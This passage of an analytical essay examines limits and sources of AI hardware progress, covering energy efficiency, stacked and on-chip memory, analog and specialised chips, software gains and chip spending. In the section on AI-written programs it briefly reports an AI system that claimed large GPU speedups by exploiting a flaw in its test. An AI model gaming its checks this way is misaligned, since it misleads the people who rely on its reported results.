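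The model also treats the name of a process as a rough measure of transistor size, which it no longer is. If it were, going from 2 nm to 1.4 nm would double the density, since (2 / 1.4)² is about 2, but TSMC promises a factor of 1.23. Process names will therefore reach 0.7 nm long before transistors have shrunk as much as the names suggest. The model leaves out matrix units and stacked chips, so its range of 2027 to 2035 is a poor guide to when AI chips will stop improving.

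Energy gives a more useful limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimated the least energy that an operation could take with the present kind of transistor:

energy per operation = energy per switch × number of switches + energy to charge the wires

The inputs are very uncertain. The number of switches per operation, for example, could be from 30 to 3,000. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations of input values and got a typical limit of 290 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. That is about 200 times the H100's efficiency, with a plausible range of 50 to 1,000 times.

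Rubin's rating works out to 1.7 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for a gain of about 170 times. That would last 42 years at the 13% a year implied by TSMC's figures for A14, or 12 years at 55% a year, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for NVIDIA's top chips from 2007 to 2025. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* draws on the same estimate and adds that chips could become about a million times as efficient if they approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Approaching that limit would require a different kind of hardware.

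The laws of physics leave plenty of room for more energy-efficient arithmetic, but Ho and colleagues only considered wires averaging up to 190 nanometres long, while data from HBM travels millimetres. At Rubin's rated speed and power, a 16-bit multiply-add takes about 1.15 picojoules. If HBM uses 5 picojoules per bit, fetching one 16-bit number takes as much energy as 70 multiply-adds. With arithmetic at the typical limit and the same HBM, it would take as much energy as 11,600 multiply-adds. Nearly all of the 170-fold gain in arithmetic efficiency would be wasted in decode unless moving data also took less energy.

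### Memory on top of the processor

Memory stacked on top of a processor could connect through the whole face of the die, whereas HBM sits beside the processor and has to connect through the die's edges. With connections 10 micrometres apart, an 800-square-millimetre die would have room for eight million of them, whereas each of Rubin's dies has 8,192 data connections to its memory. If only a tenth of the eight million carried data, each at a tenth of the speed of Rubin's HBM4 connections, the bandwidth would still be 94 terabytes per second per die, about ten times that of a Rubin die. The memory dies would also need to read enough cells at once to supply that bandwidth.

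Stacking memory on top of the processor creates a heat problem, because memory tolerates high temperatures badly. In December 2025, imec reported a simulation of four 12-layer HBM stacks on top of a GPU. The GPU reached 141.7 °C, compared with 69.1 °C in the usual side-by-side arrangement. Design changes brought this down to 70.8 °C. One of them, halving the GPU's clock speed, made training steps 28% slower, although imec expected the stacked package to do more work for its size.

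This bandwidth gain comes from a simulation, so it is still some way from appearing in a product. Stacked processor dies are closer. TSMC plans to offer A14 dies stacked on A14 dies in 2029, with 1.8 times the connection density of stacked N2 dies. Moving to stacked memory would probably resemble the switch from GDDR to HBM, with one large jump followed by smaller recurring gains as engineers pack the connections more tightly.

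### Arithmetic inside the memory

Designers can put simple arithmetic units into the memory dies instead of bringing the data closer to the processor. Each unit multiplies the weights stored next to it, and only the results travel to the processor. Samsung tried this in 2021 with a version of HBM2 and reported that it more than doubled the performance of a complete system and cut its energy use by over 70%.

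Batching limits the benefit of computing inside the memory. With a batch of 100 users, a unit inside the memory saves the GPU only one fetch of each weight but has to do all 100 multiplications, using slow circuits that take up space memory cells could use. The method suits the KV cache better than the weights, because batching doesn't reduce reads of the cache. The units can work no faster than the memory cells deliver data inside the die, so this is a one-time gain, and later improvements depend on improvements in the memory itself.

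### Weights in on-chip memory

A third way to avoid slow memory is to use only on-chip memory (SRAM). The first chip from the American company Groq has no HBM, only 230 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 80 terabytes per second, so it can read everything it stores in 3 microseconds. Rubin takes 15 milliseconds to read its HBM, 5,000 times as long, though it stores more than a thousand times as much.

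Keeping a model's weights in on-chip memory can take many chips. A model with 70 billion eight-bit weights would need 305 of Groq's chips for the weights alone, before storing any KV caches. It would need only two from Cerebras, another American company, which makes each chip from a whole wafer and gives it 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. In October 2024, Cerebras reported 2,100 tokens per second for one user of Llama 3.1 70B, using speculative decoding. Without speculative decoding, a single Rubin GPU can't exceed 137 tokens per second on the same model with 16-bit weights.

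NVIDIA has adopted the idea, licensing Groq's technology in December 2025 and announcing a rack of 256 Groq chips in March 2026. Each chip has 500 megabytes of memory, so the rack stores 128 gigabytes. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,488 gigabytes in MXFP4 and would need 12 such racks, so NVIDIA intends the chips to work alongside Rubin GPUs, which hold the caches.

Smaller transistors will help on-chip memory less than they help other parts of a chip. An SRAM cell on TSMC's 3 nm N3E process takes up 0.021 square micrometres, the same as on the earlier 5 nm process. At that size, the cells needed to store 70 gigabytes cover about 11,800 square millimetres, more than 14 of the largest dies. Storing weights on-chip therefore gives each user a large one-time gain in speed but takes a lot of silicon, and any recurring gains that might follow are weak.

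### Logarithmic numbers

A chip can avoid multiplication by storing the logarithm of each number. To multiply 8 by 4, it adds their base-two logarithms, 3 and 2, and gets 5, the logarithm of 32. Adding the products is harder, because there is no simple way to get the logarithm of 32 + 8 from 5 and 3.

In his 2021 talk on logarithmic numbers, Dally described a way to add numbers stored as logarithms. The chip splits each logarithm into a whole part and a fraction. If the only fractions are 0 and 0.5, it keeps two running totals, one for each fraction. The whole part only shifts bits left or right, so adding to either total takes little computation. At the end, the chip multiplies the second total by 2^0.5, about 1.41, and adds the result to the first, so a sum of a thousand products needs only one actual multiplication.

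NVIDIA's *LNS-Madam* (2021) estimated that training with logarithmic numbers would use 55% less energy than FP8 and over 90% less than FP32. The FP8 comparison is the relevant one, but it is out of date now that FP4 is available. An FP4 multiplier forms only four one-bit products, so removing it saves very little, and the adders remain. FP4's values, which include 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, are also close to logarithmically spaced. Designers have probably already gotten most of this gain from shorter formats.

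### Skipping small activations

Many of a network's activations are close to zero. If the chip treats them as zero, it doesn't need to multiply them or fetch their weights. In the small matrix product from the first section, the second token has the inputs 4, 0 and 1. The zero is multiplied only by the weights 1 and 3, so the chip could leave those two of the six weights in memory.

Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, removed the smallest activations from already trained Llama and Mistral models. Removing half of all activations made decoding up to 1.8 times as fast, close to the limit of 2, with little loss of accuracy.

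Batching removes most of the saving, because a chip can skip a weight only when its input is zero for every token in the batch. The first token in the small product has no zero inputs (they are 1, 2 and 3), so a chip that processes both tokens has to fetch all six weights. If half of each user's activations are zero in random places, the chip can skip a given weight half the time for one user, but only 0.5⁸ = 0.4% of the time for eight. Real zeros overlap more than random ones, but probably not enough to make the method useful in a busy data centre. A personal device with one user gets the full saving, though this is also a one-time gain.

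### Analog computing

Analog chips do arithmetic with voltages and currents. Each memory device stores a weight as its conductance, which is how easily current flows through it, and receives an input as a voltage. The current through the device equals voltage times conductance, and currents that meet on one wire add up. Two devices on the same wire, with conductances 2 and 1 and voltages 1 and 2, produce a current of 2 + 2 = 4 without any multiplier or adder. The weights never move, because the same devices store them and do the arithmetic.

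Ambrogio and colleagues (2023) at IBM built such a chip for speech recognition, with 35 million devices on a 14 nm process. It achieved up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt, far more than GPUs at the time. Rubin's FP4 rating is now equivalent to 15 trillion. That is a peak figure on a much newer process, so the comparison favors Rubin, but it shows how quickly ordinary digital chips can catch up with an unusual design while it is still in the laboratory.

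Analog results are also noisy, and converting them to digital numbers takes energy and space. Even with one device per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model would need 2,000 of IBM's chips. A product that solved these problems could bring a large one-time gain in energy efficiency, and later gains would depend on making the devices smaller and more precise.

### Chips for one kind of work

A chip designed for both prefill and decode leaves some of its hardware underused during each. Rubin CPX is designed only for prefill, while Groq's chips suit decode. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that AI agents, which work through long tasks with many steps, will make such specialisation more necessary. In agent workloads, the ratios of arithmetic to memory traffic and to memory capacity vary a lot with the model and the task, so no single chip suits them all. The paper predicts that operators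 will mix different memories and networks as well as processors.

The variation also counts against specialised chips, because the mix of work can change after an operator has bought them. Suppose 70% of a fleet's capacity is in decode chips and 30% in prefill chips, matching the work exactly. If users then switch to longer prompts and prefill becomes half the work, the prefill chips can support only 60% of the former total, and more than half of the decode capacity sits idle. A fleet of general-purpose chips could still run at full capacity. The specialised fleet would need at least 1.67 times the performance per dollar to make up for the change.

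The Canadian company Taalas has gone furthest, building the weights of Llama 3.1 8B into the circuits of its first chip, the HC1 (February 2026), so the chip never has to fetch them from memory. Taalas reports about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. Rubin would need about 0.24 milliseconds to read the same weights in NVFP4, which would limit it to roughly 4,250 tokens per second without speculative decoding.

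The weights can't change, and Llama 3.1 8B was already 19 months old when the chip came out. Taalas says it can put a new model on the chip in about two months by changing only two of the chip's layers, but buyers would still have to replace the hardware with every model. If they did so every year instead of every four, the chip would have to produce at least four times as many tokens per dollar in a year to match hardware kept for four years. One very large die holds 8 billion weights, so Kimi K3 would need about 350 dies. Fixing a model in silicon removes the memory bottleneck permanently, so after that only shrinking transistors could bring repeated gains. The approach makes most sense for small models that do a routine job for years.

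### Better software on the same chips

Software improvements can speed up chips that operators already own. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, running on a GB200 rack. Each user sends an 8,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer. For B users, reading the prompts (prefill) takes B milliseconds and keeps the arithmetic units busy, while writing the answers (decode) takes 868 + 0.5 × B milliseconds and keeps the memory busy. With chunked prefill, the rack reads the next prompts while it writes the current answers, so it uses the arithmetic units and the memory at the same time.

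| Users at once | One phase after the other | Overlapped | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,168 ms | 969 ms | 1.21× |
| 869 | 2,172 ms | 1,304 ms | 1.67× |
| 2,000 | 3,868 ms | 3,000 ms | 1.29× |

Overlapping two tasks can speed them up by at most a factor of 2, and only if both take equally long. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding multiplies total throughput by another 1.6 to 2. It triples decode speed at a given batch size but does not speed up prefill.

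The researchers then compared their calculation with 111 real runs of Kimi K2.5, a closely related model. The software in those runs used 65% of the rated arithmetic speed and 30% of the rated bandwidth, which lowers the estimate for a rack from about 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. Perfect software would therefore increase speed by a factor of about 1.6 for this model and workload, much less than the fivefold headroom in Fu's argument about training.

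Measured speedups from better software on unchanged hardware are often around twofold. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) raised utilisation in the attention step on the H100 from 35% to as much as 75%. The GB300 rack's output on Kimi K3 rose 2.4-fold after August 2026. Cerebras increased its speed on Llama 3.1 70B from 450 to 2,100 tokens per second within about two months of launching its service, partly by adding speculative decoding. New chips and models tend to start with poor software, so similar gains recur with each generation. But these gains only bring each chip closer to its own peak, so they add nothing to the long-term trend if each generation starts as badly tuned as the last.

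Long tasks leave more room for software improvements. SemiAnalysis explains that agents' long conversations fill the HBM with KV caches, so operators have to move some of them to ordinary memory or solid-state drives and bring them back before they are needed. How well the software does this can affect performance as much as the chip does.

### Models designed for the chip

Developers can also change the model to suit the hardware. Kimi K2.6 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed version of the KV cache. According to Epoch AI, this requires about four times as much arithmetic in the attention step as the ordinary method, but far less memory traffic. The extra arithmetic is worthwhile in decode because the arithmetic units are mostly idle then.

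By the same figures, Kimi's cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token in an eight-bit format. Llama 3 70B needs 164 kilobytes, although it has less than a tenth of the parameters. In the earlier example of Llama on one Rubin GPU, reading the caches limited total output to 11,700 tokens per second at 10,000 tokens per conversation. With caches as small as Kimi's, the limit would be about 55,000 tokens per second. No new generation of HBM has brought a comparable improvement. The cache can't shrink to nothing, so the gain from each such idea is limited, but researchers can look for others without waiting for a new factory.

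Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, treats all of these sources as parts of one product:

efficiency = silicon × number formats × model architecture × systems

Lu then considers what a fixed supply of power can achieve. If efficiency doubles every two years, ten years of training add up to about 90 times the starting amount of computing. If efficiency never improves, they add up to 11 times that amount. With the exponent Lu uses, the part of the loss above its minimum falls by 25% in the first case and by 14% in the second. The paper's title goes too far, because a developer can also keep scaling by using more power and money, as the industry now does. But in the formula, any of the other factors can replace one that has stopped growing, such as number formats.

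It is hard to say how fast the other sources of gains can grow. Lu cites a doubling of image-recognition training efficiency every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, and a 280-fold fall over about two years in the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5. Smaller models, better chips and competition also lowered that price, so it is a poor measure of software progress alone.

### Programs written by AI

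If AI systems can write the small programs that run on chips, software gains could come faster. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) used language models to propose and test changes to code. It made one matrix-multiplication program for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average, and an attention program up to 32.5% faster. The matrix-multiplication speedup shortened Gemini's training by 1%, which implies that the program took up only about 5% of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that, so large gains require an AI system to improve many programs at once.

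Such results also need careful checking. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its AI system had made GPU programs run 10 to 100 times as fast. Users soon found that the system had exploited a flaw in the test, and the company acknowledged the error. The evidence from 2025 supports gains of tens of per cent for individual programs. AI systems have become far better at programming since then, so larger gains are plausible. To get past the ceiling on utilisation, they would have to find better model designs or better chips.

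### More chips

Spending has contributed more to recent growth than any of these candidates. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold.

Epoch AI's sales and price data show how purchases can hide slow progress in the chips themselves. The table sums Epoch's quarterly figures, in 2025 dollars, for chips with known prices.

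| Period | Spending per quarter | Performance per dollar | Computing power sold per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to mid-2024 | $3.8 billion to $26.9 billion (7.1×) | 1.06× | 7.6× |
| Mid-2024 to end of 2025 | $26.9 billion to $60.1 billion (2.2×) | 2.4× | 5.3× |

In the first period, the amount of computing sold rose more than sevenfold, almost entirely because buyers spent more. Computing per dollar hardly improved, so growth in the total greatly overstated the progress in AI hardware. In the second period, about half of the growth on a logarithmic scale came from better performance per dollar, mainly from Blackwell chips, and the rest came from higher spending.

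*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) concludes that the growth in training compute, 4.1-fold a year since 2010, relied mainly on larger supercomputers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the performance of the leading supercomputers doubled every nine months and their purchase cost every 13 months, which is growth of 2.5-fold and 1.9-fold a year. Performance per dollar therefore improved by about 33% a year, and higher spending accounts for about 70% of the performance growth on a logarithmic scale.

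The latest figures may understate what new chips can add. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA had not recorded any sales of Rubin by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, so the current growth rate may reflect a lull between generations. New chips can also increase the computing power shipped within months. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the number of TPUs that Broadcom produced and shipped for Google rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but their total computing power doubled because more of them were a newer model.

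### Inference capacity

Operations per second are a poor measure of how much text the world's chips can produce. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduces an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity per unit of 8-bit computing capacity therefore rose about 1.8-fold.

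This is good evidence that better data movement can make up for slower growth in arithmetic. But Blackwell racks replaced older servers that same year, and the move from eight linked chips to 72 is hard to repeat for models of today's size. Some of the extra factor of 1.8 is therefore probably a one-time gain.

Demand seems to be growing even faster. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens that Google and other providers process was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens with a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because providers can switch to smaller models. If the gap is real, prices for the best models should rise, which would give developers a strong reason to pursue the software and design changes above.

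### What more chips cost

The number of chips can grow every year, but each increase costs about as much as the chips it adds. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Industry-wide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI expects that speeding up the build-out further would take dramatic economic changes. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the group would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings to keep expanding.

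Electricity sets another limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculated that the chips it tracks would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. By July 2026, AI as a whole was using tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State. If chips stopped becoming more efficient, power use would grow as fast as computing does.

If chip progress slows, buyers will have to increase spending much faster to keep computing power growing at the same rate. At the end of 2025, they were spending about $240 billion a year on the chips in Epoch AI's table. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, they can sustain 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power by raising spending to about $680 billion a year after two years. If performance per dollar stops improving, they would need to spend $1.5 trillion. Buyers could probably afford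 $680 billion, but $1.5 trillion would exceed all current capital spending on AI, including buildings and power supply.

Growth in spending will have to slow at some point, and growth in the total computing power sold will then depend much more on improvements in the chips. If spending grew by 20% a year and performance per dollar by 18%, the rate for 16-bit arithmetic between the V100 and Rubin, the computing power sold would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.
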